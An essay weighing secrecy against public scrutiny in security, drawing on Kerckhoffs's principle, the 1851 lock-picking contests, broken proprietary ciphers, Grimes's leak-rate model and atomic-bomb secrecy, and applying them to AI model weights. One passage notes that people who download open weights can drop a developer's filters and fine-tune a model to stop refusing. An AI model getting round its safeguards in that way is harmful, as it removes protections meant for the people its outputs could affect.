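# Does secrecy improve security? The case for public scrutiny of powerful technologies, applied to AI

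## What can be kept secret, and the argument for openness

Security by obscurity means protecting a system mainly by keeping secret how it works. Most computer security specialists think poorly of it. They usually advise assuming that attackers will learn how the system works, and having as many outside experts as possible look for its weaknesses first. AI developers now face a similar choice when they decide whether to publish their models, their safety research and news of what their systems can do.

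The advice conflicts with an older piece of folk wisdom. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire (2004) begins *New paper on Security and Obscurity* by asking how disclosure can both improve security and harm it. Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, was writing to a mailing list called Full Disclosure. Full disclosure is also the term for publishing a flaw to everyone at once, so some of his readers may have disliked his conclusion that both sayings are often wrong.

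Three years earlier, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compared a military base with a company network. The commander of the base does not post the location of its booby traps on the internet. The owner of the network, though, has to tell business partners a good deal about its hardware and software so that their systems can connect to it, and he wants to know just as much about the parts he buys. Soldiers also disagree about secrecy. Sun Tzu held that all warfare rests on deception, while Clausewitz gave deception a minor role and favored overwhelming force at the point of attack.

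### Keys, designs, flaws and capabilities

Distinguishing keys from designs resolves some of the disagreement. A key is a short secret, such as a password or the combination of a safe, that its owner can easily replace if it leaks. Nobody in this debate wants people to publish their keys. A design is how a system works, such as the algorithm of a cipher. Every copy of the system shares the design, and it is hard to change once it becomes known.

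CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that the programmers' slogan is only a warning against relying on the wrong kind of secret. "Security by obscurity" is a pejorative term for breaking Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Keys make better secrets than designs for two reasons. First, people can use different keys in different places, so losing one does only local damage, whereas a design is hard to vary. Second, when a machine picks the key at random, anyone can calculate how much guessing an attacker faces. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, but there is no such figure for the difficulty of guessing a design. CITP explains the military's loose-lips rule by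 saying that soldiers often can't rely on a key instead. The navy has to hide a troopship's route, for example, because it can't encrypt the ship.

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to do harm. The SQL Slammer worm of early 2003 was an exploit, and the flaw it used was a mistake in a Microsoft database program. According to *Internet Shield*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2003), the worm disrupted Seattle's emergency telephone network and many of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines. Keeping a flaw secret does not remove it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues that the danger lies in the flaw itself, not in the particular attack a researcher happened to find, so someone else may find another way to exploit it.

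A capability is something a person or machine can do. Its owner can tell everyone that it exists but restrict who uses it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model built to find and exploit software flaws. O'Connor and Roccia write in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that only vetted partners could use the model at first, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

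The existence of a capability can be a separate secret, sometimes the more valuable one. Britain spent much of the Second World War hiding its codebreakers' ability to read messages from Germany's Enigma cipher machine, because Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had found out. News that a capability exists can also help imitators, who learn that it is possible and roughly where to look. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) makes this point about the Mythos announcement, saying it showed that a certain recipe of computing power, models trained on software and supporting programs works, and that others can follow it. The post adds that people in the field already knew this was possible, so the announcement may have given away less than it seems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk that arises from spreading true information an information hazard.

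Model weights, the last item in the table below, need a longer explanation, which follows it.

| The secret | Whom the keeper usually wants to keep out | What happens if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Everyone else | The owner changes it, often within minutes |
| Design | Attackers and business rivals | The keeper has to redesign every copy, or live with it |
| Flaw | Criminals, but often customers and regulators too | Attackers and repairers start a race |
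| Exploit | The maker of the product it attacks | The maker can repair the flaw, and other attackers can copy the method |
| Capability | Rivals and people who would misuse it | Others can do the same thing |
| Existence of a capability | Rivals and intended targets | Rivals start copying, targets change their habits |
| Model weights | Rivals and people who would misuse the model | Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, for good |

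The middle column matters because an organisation's stated reason for secrecy may not be its real one. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, using terms from a later paper by Swire, distinguishes a security motive, which concerns attackers, from a competitive motive, which concerns the organisation's market. A company that hides its design from competitors will naturally say it is thinking of criminals, and it may be thinking of both. Organisations can also tell one audience and not another. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep telephone companies' reports of large network outages from the public, because it feared terrorists would use them as a guide. Schneier, in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, objected that secrecy helps security only in limited circumstances, and that hiding information about flaws and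 reliability is not one of them.

### Model weights

A large AI model is a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The trained weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change its behavior. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks guided by more than 100 experts.

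People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls, such as a chat page. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but a fully open-source model also comes with its training data and training code, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. Meta's Llama models, for example, have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence and no published training code. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat openness as a spectrum in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

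The distinction affects how much an outside examiner can do. With the weights, researchers can test a model as hard as they like and study what happens inside it. But they cannot rebuild it from scratch without the data and the code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Weights are also just numbers, and nobody can yet read a whole model the way a programmer can read published source code line by line and see a mistake.

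Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, and monitor accounts for abuse. People who download the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and they can train it to stop refusing. Bengio and colleagues add that no one can recall every copy of an open-weight model, and that its developer cannot make users install a corrected version.

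Weights therefore don't fit neatly into the older distinction between keys and designs. A thief could carry them off like a key, but they are as expensive to replace as a design. Hiding them can also serve a different purpose. A bank hides the combination of its safe to protect the safe, whereas a developer who withholds weights on safety grounds is mostly protecting other people from misuse of the model. Repairing the model does not help those people if the attacker already has an unrepaired copy.

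### The argument in five premises

Supporters of openness tend to state their conclusion briefly. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, with more than 1,800 signatures, asserts that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Schneier signed it, as did people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, companies with a commercial stake in open models. *when guardrails go wrong*, a 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same claim with a metaphor about sunlight. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

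1. Secrets leak, or other people rediscover them.
2. Disclosure gives defenders more than it gives attackers.
3. More independent examiners find more flaws.
4. Someone fixes the flaws that examiners find, and does so in time.
5. Secrecy weakens the keeper's incentive to fix things, and it hides failure.

Besides spies and careless employees, Premise 1 covers rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a flaw or result that someone is keeping secret. An outsider may also not need the secret if there is a substitute, meaning another route to the same capability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or independent development. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, by one of the people who spread the slogan around 1990, uses Schneier's word "brittle" for a cipher that depends on a secret algorithm, because little or no protection remains once attackers discover the algorithm.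 Hugging Face argues that AI is making this problem worse for companies that hide their code, because AI tools are getting better at working out how a finished program operates without its source.

Premise 2 is a claim about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a piece of knowledge or a tool helps attackers or defenders more. The premise fails in some cases, such as publishing a troopship's route, which can help an enemy but gives the crew no new information. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's view that openness works best when defenders are numerous and scattered, and nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, or order them to act.

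The third and fourth premises belong together, since a flaw that examiners find and nobody repairs mainly helps attackers. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caution that open source code improves security only if people actually study it and its developers fix mistakes promptly. The usual way to arrange this is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix. Until then, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps quiet for an agreed period called the embargo. Even a good fix leaves a patch gap, the time between the fix becoming visible and users installing it, when an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong.

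Premise 5 is about the people who keep the secret. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, and government agencies to do the same because they face no market test. Hall and colleagues blame customers' inability to see the harm, because a seller gains little by improving a system if buyers cannot tell a safe one from an unsafe one. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, think that silence about a weakness in the internet's domain name system, its directory of addresses, probably delayed the cryptographic protection it needed. Attackers knew about the weakness long before most defenders did.

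### Which premises the conclusion needs

People use "openness" for two different conclusions. The modest one is that nobody should rely on a hidden design as the main protection. Premise 1 and the fact that designs are hard to change are nearly enough to support it. The ambitious one is that publishing makes people safer than secrecy would, which requires much more support.

A small calculation with a single flaw shows how much. Suppose that if its finder publishes it, attackers need *a* days to build an exploit and users have a fix after *d* days. If the finder and the maker keep it secret instead, attackers learn to exploit it anyway after *s* days, and the maker's own fix reaches users after *k* days. Users are then exposed for *d* − *a* days under publication and *k* − *s* days under secrecy, assuming that attackers get there first in both cases. Publication is better when

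*d* − *a* < *k* − *s*, which is the same as *k* − *d* > *s* − *a*.

The left side of the rearranged version is the time that publication saves the defenders, and the right side is the time it saves the attackers. So for a single flaw, premise 2 is the ambitious conclusion itself, and the other premises are reasons for believing it. Premise 1 implies that *s* is short, premises 3 and 4 that *d* is short, and premise 5 that *k* is long. Some version of premise 1 is essential, because secrecy does users no harm if attackers would never have learned of the flaw. Premise 5 is not essential, since a conscientious keeper can make it false by fixing flaws quickly in private, but the case for publishing then has to rest on the other premises.

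Now put in some invented numbers. Let *a* be 10 days, *d* 40 and *k* 90. Publication exposes users for 30 days. If attackers would have found the flaw on their own after 30 days, secrecy exposes users for 60, and publishing was right. If they would have needed 80 days, secrecy exposes users for only 10. The secret still got out, exactly as premise 1 predicts, and keeping it was worth it all the same. (Counting days is crude, of course. Full disclosure may also bring in attackers who would never have found the flaw, and some days of exposure are much worse than others.)

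Secrecy can improve security in ways the slogan leaves out. Hall and colleagues, who favour transparency, grant that hiding how a well-built system works may well make it harder to attack, since the attacker has to find that out first. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a wiki entry against relying on secrecy, includes the example of British codebreakers, who were set back in their work on Enigma because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. Some defenders can also replace a secret before it stops being useful. In Swire's example, a leaf-covered pit on a garden path catches a trespasser once, and then word gets round. But an owner who keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones is in effect changing a key, so knowing where last week's pits were doesn't help.

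AI developers cannot renew their weights like that, so the value of withholding them depends on how soon a substitute appears. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual lag at only several months. That is enough time for a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders have a capability before its developer releases it to everyone. A delay of months is worth having if they use it to repair the systems that the capability threatens. Otherwise, attackers eventually get the capability while those systems are still unrepaired.

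## Kerckhoffs's principle: security that survives a known design

The rule against relying on a hidden design dates from the age of the telegraph. In the early 1880s, the French army let hardly anyone but its commanders-in-chief send messages in cipher, although General Lewal, a former head of its staff college, wanted every commander of a column or post to be able to do so. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, traced the restriction to the army's dependence on secret equipment, in this case a code dictionary. If many officers carried the dictionary, the enemy could capture a copy in any skirmish, even if every officer was loyal.

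Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it when they like. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe think that people often forget the part about changing the key, which is important because changing the key is how a system survives capture.

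Still, Kerckhoffs didn't think that changing keys could make up for a weak cipher. Some experts held that a cipher only had to resist for three or four hours, since orders soon go stale and the key can be changed. He answered that a besieged town's message to its relief army stays sensitive for much longer. An enemy who deciphers one message can also immediately read every other message in the same key, and nobody should count on changing keys in time during a long campaign. He wanted the war ministry to accept only methods that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. That goes further than his second requirement, which a cipher can meet even if its owner keeps the design secret.

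The American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the requirement into a formal assumption. In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible operations *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₘ. The sender turns a message *M* into a cryptogram *E* = *T*ᵢ*M*, and the key determines which operation *i* to use. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family of operations and the probability of each key, but not the key that the correspondents chose. A family with only one operation therefore gives no secrecy at all. (Shannon had first set out this material in a confidential report of 1946.)

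Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. He answered that assuming they do is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will find out eventually. He also answered that uncertainty about the design can count as part of the key. Suppose a codebreaker thinks that a message came from one of 1,000 ciphers, all equally likely. Having to try them all multiplies the work by about 1,000. Adding ten binary digits, or bits, to the key would have about the same effect, since 2^10 is 1,024. So hiding the design does help, but a slightly longer key would help as much. And when the design leaks, every user loses those ten bits at once. This calculation doesn't cover an entirely new design, which isn't on the codebreaker's list. For that case, Shannon relied on his expectation that the enemy would learn the design in time.

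### Why the secret should be a key

Many people have to know a design, including the engineers who develop it, the factory workers who build it and the technicians who repair it, and every device on sale contains it. An enemy can get hold of the design through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering (working out how a finished product operates), according to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*. Only the people or devices at the two ends of a conversation need the key. It is short enough to deliver separately, and if a machine picks it at random, studying the product reveals nothing about the key.

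Suppose an attacker knows the design completely and can test 10^12 keys a second. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 × 10^12, so the attacker can try them all in about a second. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and the attacker would have to try half of them on average to find the right one. That would take 1.7 × 10^26 seconds, or about 5 × 10^18 years, which is several hundred million times the age of the universe. The longer key has only 88 more bits, the equivalent of 11 characters of computer text.

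This calculation assumes that the attacker can do no better than guess, which is often false. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another, which gives 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. The same attacker would need roughly six million years on average to guess the right one. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English are enough to determine the solution, and people solve these ciphers by hand as newspaper puzzles. Some letters are more common than others, so the solver can work out the key a piece at a time. The number of keys therefore gives only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, and the designer may not know how much weaker the cipher actually is.

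### The lock controversy of 1851

English lockmakers had learned this thirty years before Kerckhoffs wrote. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd grant that trying every combination of a good lock might take "the lives of a dozen Methuselahs". But a picker who can test the moving parts one by one has a much easier job. A lock with six parts and ten positions for each has a million combinations, but testing each part separately would take at most 60 trials.

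Alfred Hobbs, an American lockmaker's representative, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851. According to a press report of the time, reprinted in Cabinet (2006), the English had thought their Bramah and Chubb locks as impregnable as Gibraltar. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, Hobbs opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster within 25 minutes, then locked it again in seven minutes. For decades, the Bramah company had displayed a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Arbitrators sealed the padlock so that Hobbs could reach only the keyhole, and gave him 30 days. He picked it after 51 hours of work, according to *The spectacle of security*, a history of these contests (Churchill, 2015).

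Both companies had patented their locks, so the designs were already public, and people quarrelled over whether to discuss the flaws. *The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong class of person. The treatise replies that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more about it than locksmiths could teach them. People usually credit Hobbs with that line, but George Dodd wrote the text from Hobbs's materials, Charles Tomlinson revised it, and Hobbs corrected the proofs.

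Publicity did produce better locks. Chubb changed its mechanism to block the method Hobbs had used, and lock patents multiplied in the 1850s, partly because a new law had made patents easier to get. It is less clear that property became safer. George Price, a safe-maker, searched for a case of a thief picking a good modern lock and found none. In 1865 burglars who robbed a jeweller in Cornhill ignored the lock on his safe and hammered wedges into the frame until they could wrench the door open. Churchill suspects that the contests had led makers to concentrate on locks and neglect the rest of the safe.

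### Four secret ciphers

The lockmakers let rivals see their products, but many makers of electronic products in the 1980s and 1990s kept their ciphers secret. The table lists four whose designs outsiders eventually worked out. Its last column uses the guessing speed from the earlier example, so it ignores any shortcuts.

| Cipher | In use from | Outsiders had the full design in | Key length | Time to try every key |
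|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVDs) | 1996 | 1999 | 40 bits | 1 second |
| A5/1 (GSM mobile phones) | 1991 | 1999 | 64 bits | 7 months |
| Crypto-1 (Mifare Classic cards) | 1994 | 2008 | 48 bits | 5 minutes |
| TEA1 (TETRA radios) | mid-1990s | 2023 | 80 bits, cut to 32 | 0.004 seconds |

The DVD cipher was broken after three years. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous partners released a program that unscrambled films, after finding a key in a badly protected software player. Within weeks Frank Stevenson published weaknesses in the cipher that removed most of the need to guess keys. The film industry couldn't alter the discs and players it had already sold. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. Hall and colleagues mention copy protection as a field where obscurity is still common. It is hard to avoid there because the film company is trying to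 keep out the player's owner, and the key is inside the player, so keeping the key secret has most of the drawbacks of keeping a design secret.

An outline of GSM's A5/1 cipher leaked in 1994, and Marc Briceno worked out the rest from a handset in 1999. The following year Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner showed that an ordinary computer could find the key to a call in about a second, given two minutes of the cipher's output and a large calculation done once in advance. Networks kept using A5/1 for years because a replacement had to work in both the phones and the base stations.

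Mifare Classic is a chip used in transport tickets and door passes. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz reconstructed much of its cipher from photographs of the chip in 2007, and a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands completed the work in 2008. The group could then recover a card's key in under a second. The manufacturer, NXP, sued to stop publication and lost. A Dutch court held that the harm came from selling a faulty chip, not from the article describing it. Transport companies had to pay for new cards.

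The ciphers in TETRA, the radio system of many police forces and emergency services, stayed secret longest. The European standards body ETSI published most of the standard but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement, as Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* describes. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, bought radios on eBay and extracted the ciphers from them. It then gave makers and users more than 18 months to prepare before announcing five flaws in July 2023. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reports that more than 100 countries use TETRA in critical infrastructure.

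The worst flaw was that TEA1 reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits. Vumetric's *TETRA radio comms used by emergency heroes easily cracked, say experts* (2023) reports that the researchers called this intentional weakening. According to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*, ETSI objected to the word "backdoor" and said that export controls determine how strong such encryption may be. Both accounts can be true, and in either case a police force that thought it was buying 80 bits could not check. Critical Comms also relayed advice that a second layer of encryption, from one handset to the other, would make up for the weakness. In 2025 the same researchers found that one such layer cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. ETSI had by then decided to publish its TETRA ciphers, including the new ones.

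These cases prove less than people often claim. Three of the four ciphers had keys so short that publishing the design would not have saved them, and governments that restricted the export of strong encryption deserve some of the blame. The list is also biased, because it leaves out ciphers that are still secret, and outsiders don't know how good those are. But the pattern extends well beyond these four. *Where's Crypto?* (2020), a paper about software that automatically finds proprietary ciphers inside finished programs, cites published attacks on two satellite-phone standards and on A5/2, GSM's deliberately weaker cipher. In the TETRA case, secrecy let a crippling weakness go uncorrected for more than 25 years. It is unknown whether any intelligence agency was listening during that time.

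### An open competition, and ciphers that only insiders saw

In 1997 the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a successor to the government's ageing 56-bit cipher. Every entrant had to publish a full description. Fifteen designs qualified, and their designers and other cryptographers spent the next two years trying to break them. Cryptographers in the audience found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, during its presentation at the first conference. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. The American government approved AES for its own classified information in 2003. By 2011 the best published attack on the full 128-bit version was about four times faster than guessing, and would still take more than 10^18 years at the speed used above.

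Open competitions can also miss weaknesses for a long time. Hall and colleagues cite SIKE, a leading candidate in a later NIST competition for ciphers that resist quantum computers. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core, using a method that had been public since 2011. Few people depended on SIKE because NIST had not yet adopted it. But a published cipher that everybody uses can also fail, and then everybody is exposed. Brumfiel and McLaughlin (2026), in *NSA and AI companies say data encryption is at risk*, reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and several companies had urgently called for upgrades to cryptography. The cause of the alarm was still unclear.

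Government ciphers are the best evidence that a design can be secure without public scrutiny. The NSA designed a cipher called Skipjack in secret, and in 1993 the government let five outside experts examine it under confidentiality. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. For at least the next decade, nobody published an attack on all 32 rounds that was better than guessing the key. The chip that contained Skipjack was flawed, however. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, found that users could defeat the feature that was supposed to give the police access to their calls.

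East Germany's T-310, a cipher for teleprinter messages, is a weaker example of the same kind. According to *Weak Keys and Cryptanalysis of a Cold War Block Cipher* (2019), East German and Soviet cryptologists examined it in 1980, about 3,800 machines were in use by 1989, and nobody published an attack until 2018. But outsiders had nothing to examine for the first decade or so, and few had much reason to attack it after 1990. The NSA could do without public reviewers because it employed a large staff to break other countries' ciphers. A committee designing radios or DVD players has no such staff, so its secret cipher gets neither kind of scrutiny. That probably explains more of the difference than secrecy itself does.

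### What the principle leaves open

Skipjack was secret for years and still met Kerckhoffs's requirement, since publishing it gave attackers no useful shortcut. His principle concerns how to design a system, and an owner can follow it without publishing anything. Hall and colleagues take the same view of computer security as a whole. Their alternative to obscurity, "security by transparency", is a way of deciding what to tell whom, and it does not require disclosing every detail. They accept hiding a good design as one protection among several, but say that relying on secrecy is risky and can give the owner false confidence. Companies commonly put a publicly tested cipher inside a product whose overall design they keep secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

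One way to tell whether a system relies on a secret design is to suppose that an attacker has its complete documentation. Secrecy was the main protection if the maker would then have to replace every device, as with Mifare Classic, and only an extra if users would at most need to change their keys. AI developers who hide how their safety filters work can apply the same test to those filters. The test is harder to apply to model weights, which are not clearly either a key or a design.

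Hall and colleagues also want designers to state which threats a system does not protect against, so that users can plan for them. Even with the algorithm kept secret, a police force could have taken precautions if its supplier had said that TEA1 would not stop a determined eavesdropper.

Some systems have no secret key to protect them once their design is known. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* points out that steganography, which hides the existence of a message, depends entirely on obscurity. Shannon left it out of his theory because he considered it mainly a psychological problem. Hall and colleagues found another difficulty in AI systems that score people or content by some measure. Publishing the measure lets people game it, which may make the system worse at its job, but outsiders can't properly check the system for bias without seeing the measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good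 equivalent in computer security that would suggest a solution.

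## How secrets are lost: leaks, theft and independent discovery

The Dutch researchers extracted the TETRA ciphers using second-hand radios. A secret can also be lost when an insider reveals it, on purpose or by accident. A rival may steal it by breaking in or recruiting a spy. Outsiders may infer it from something its keeper can't avoid showing, such as a product on sale. Others may discover the same thing independently.

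If these routes work independently, their rates add up. Suppose that a certain secret faces a rate of 0.02 a year from leaks, 0.03 from theft, 0.05 from inference and 0.10 from rediscovery. The total is 0.20 a year, so the secret lasts five years on average, and its chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−0.2*t*). A keeper who prevented every leak and every theft would cut the total only to 0.15, and the average life would rise to less than seven years. Guards can't stop people elsewhere from working on the same problem. (The routes aren't fully independent in practice, since a leaked hint can speed up rediscovery.)

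### How fast insiders leak

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put a number on leaks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out long ago. If *N* people know a secret, and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that nobody does so that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes takes the chance that somebody does, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as the yearly rate of exposure. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then

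*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the NSA's mass surveillance of the internet, the Tuskegee study that left black men's syphilis untreated, and the FBI's unsound forensic tests. In each case he assumed that the secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The NSA programme lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013, and the agency had 30,000 staff, which gives *p* = 4.09 × 10^−6, or about four in a million. Grimes used this estimate, the lowest of the three, because it gives conspiracies the best chance of staying secret. The table shows what it implies.

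| People who know | Out within 5 years | Out within 10 years | Out within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 33% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 97% | almost certain |

The formula holds only if the number of insiders stays the same. Grimes had also applied it to one-off plots whose members gradually die, and found that the chance of exposure rose for some decades and then fell. That can't be right, because *L* is the chance that the secret has already come out, which can't decrease over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes this by replacing the multiplication by *t* with a sum of the changing rate over time. The results for a constant number of insiders stand, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) starts from the corrected form.

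The yearly rate in Grimes's formula also can't exceed one, however many people know the secret. Using *pN* as the rate would avoid this, and makes almost no difference for a few thousand insiders. For the 411,000 people who would have had to keep quiet about a faked moon landing, the change shortens the time to a 95% chance of exposure from 3.7 years to 1.8. The error overstates how long secrets last, so it doesn't weaken Grimes's argument.

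The estimate of *p* is a bigger problem, since it comes entirely from secrets that got out. Grimes concedes that this may make it too high, but says he made other choices that lower it, such as counting the NSA's whole staff as insiders when far fewer knew. But nobody can say how much to correct for secrets that never got out. The rates from his three cases also vary widely. The FBI scandal's rate is 60 times the NSA's, and using it raises the chance that 1,000 people lose a secret within ten years from 4% to 89%.

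Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, is a useful test of Grimes's formula. About 9,000 people worked there by the end of the Second World War, and the public didn't learn that they had broken Enigma until the 1970s. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, such a secret has roughly a one in three chance of lasting that long, so its survival took some luck but isn't very surprising. But the Soviet government had known since the war, because one of the codebreakers, John Cairncross, was a Soviet agent. The formula covers only exposure to the public, and a rival may learn a secret decades earlier.

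### The atomic bomb

Physicists tried to keep the atomic bomb secret before any government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His colleagues thought the reaction wouldn't work, and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* says they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. Nobody knew about fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, until the end of 1938.

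A chain reaction needs each fission to release neutrons that can cause more fissions. In early 1939 only two groups were looking for those neutrons in the right way: Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, and one at Columbia University that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi. Szilard wrote to Joliot about secrecy and promised a cable, but sent none for weeks. In March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which the Columbia group had just discovered independently. Szilard and his friends then persuaded Columbia to hold back its papers and won promises of support from physicists in Washington, Britain and Denmark. Joliot refused because he thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. He had also seen a mistaken American news agency report that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the discovery.

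In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Weart thinks Szilard came very close to keeping such results secret. That may be generous, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and no pact among other countries could have stopped German physicists from doing the next experiment themselves.

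The physicists did better in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, Columbia's senior physicist, eventually took Szilard's side, and the result went unpublished. German physicists got their own measurement of carbon wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart writes that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But nobody knows how much sooner the right figure for carbon would have got Germany a reactor, and its project had other troubles. In *David Holloway's Interview*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on it.

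By the summer of 1940 a committee of American physicists was reading every paper on fission before it appeared and withholding the sensitive ones. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were building a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet physicists had also made progress on their own. According to Holloway, two of them started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain and worked out in 1941 that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. Peierls and Otto Frisch had reached the same conclusion in a secret memorandum the year before.

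The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. In *Why spy?* (2015), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that security officers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, tapped telephones and opened letters without catching a single spy. One of the spies they missed, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. Two historians identified a fourth spy only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

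The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on Holloway's research, estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. On that estimate, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. Wellerstein is wary of such figures, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves and didn't entirely trust what the spies had sent. The Soviet Union also needed uranium, which stolen designs could not provide. In August 1945 it did not know where its uranium would come from, and by 1951 its bomb programme had more than 600,000 workers, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

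### Working out the bomb from public sources

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the atomic bomb project. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, explains that it was meant to satisfy curiosity and to show the project's scientists what they could safely discuss. It left out a good deal, including implosion, the method used to set off the Nagasaki bomb. That autumn, nine physicists and other scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, studied the report and prewar research and wrote a book that included a simplified account of implosion.

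The army's censors then had a problem. They could hardly ask the group to delete particular sentences without confirming that those sentences were right. One official accused the group of having seen secret reports, since how else could they know the word "implosion"? It was in the dictionary, they replied. The censors eventually got the passage removed, and the government kept implosion classified until 1951, well after the Soviet test. (A naval officer who had worked on the bomb suspected that the group had tested its guesses on people from Los Alamos, so this may not have been pure inference.)

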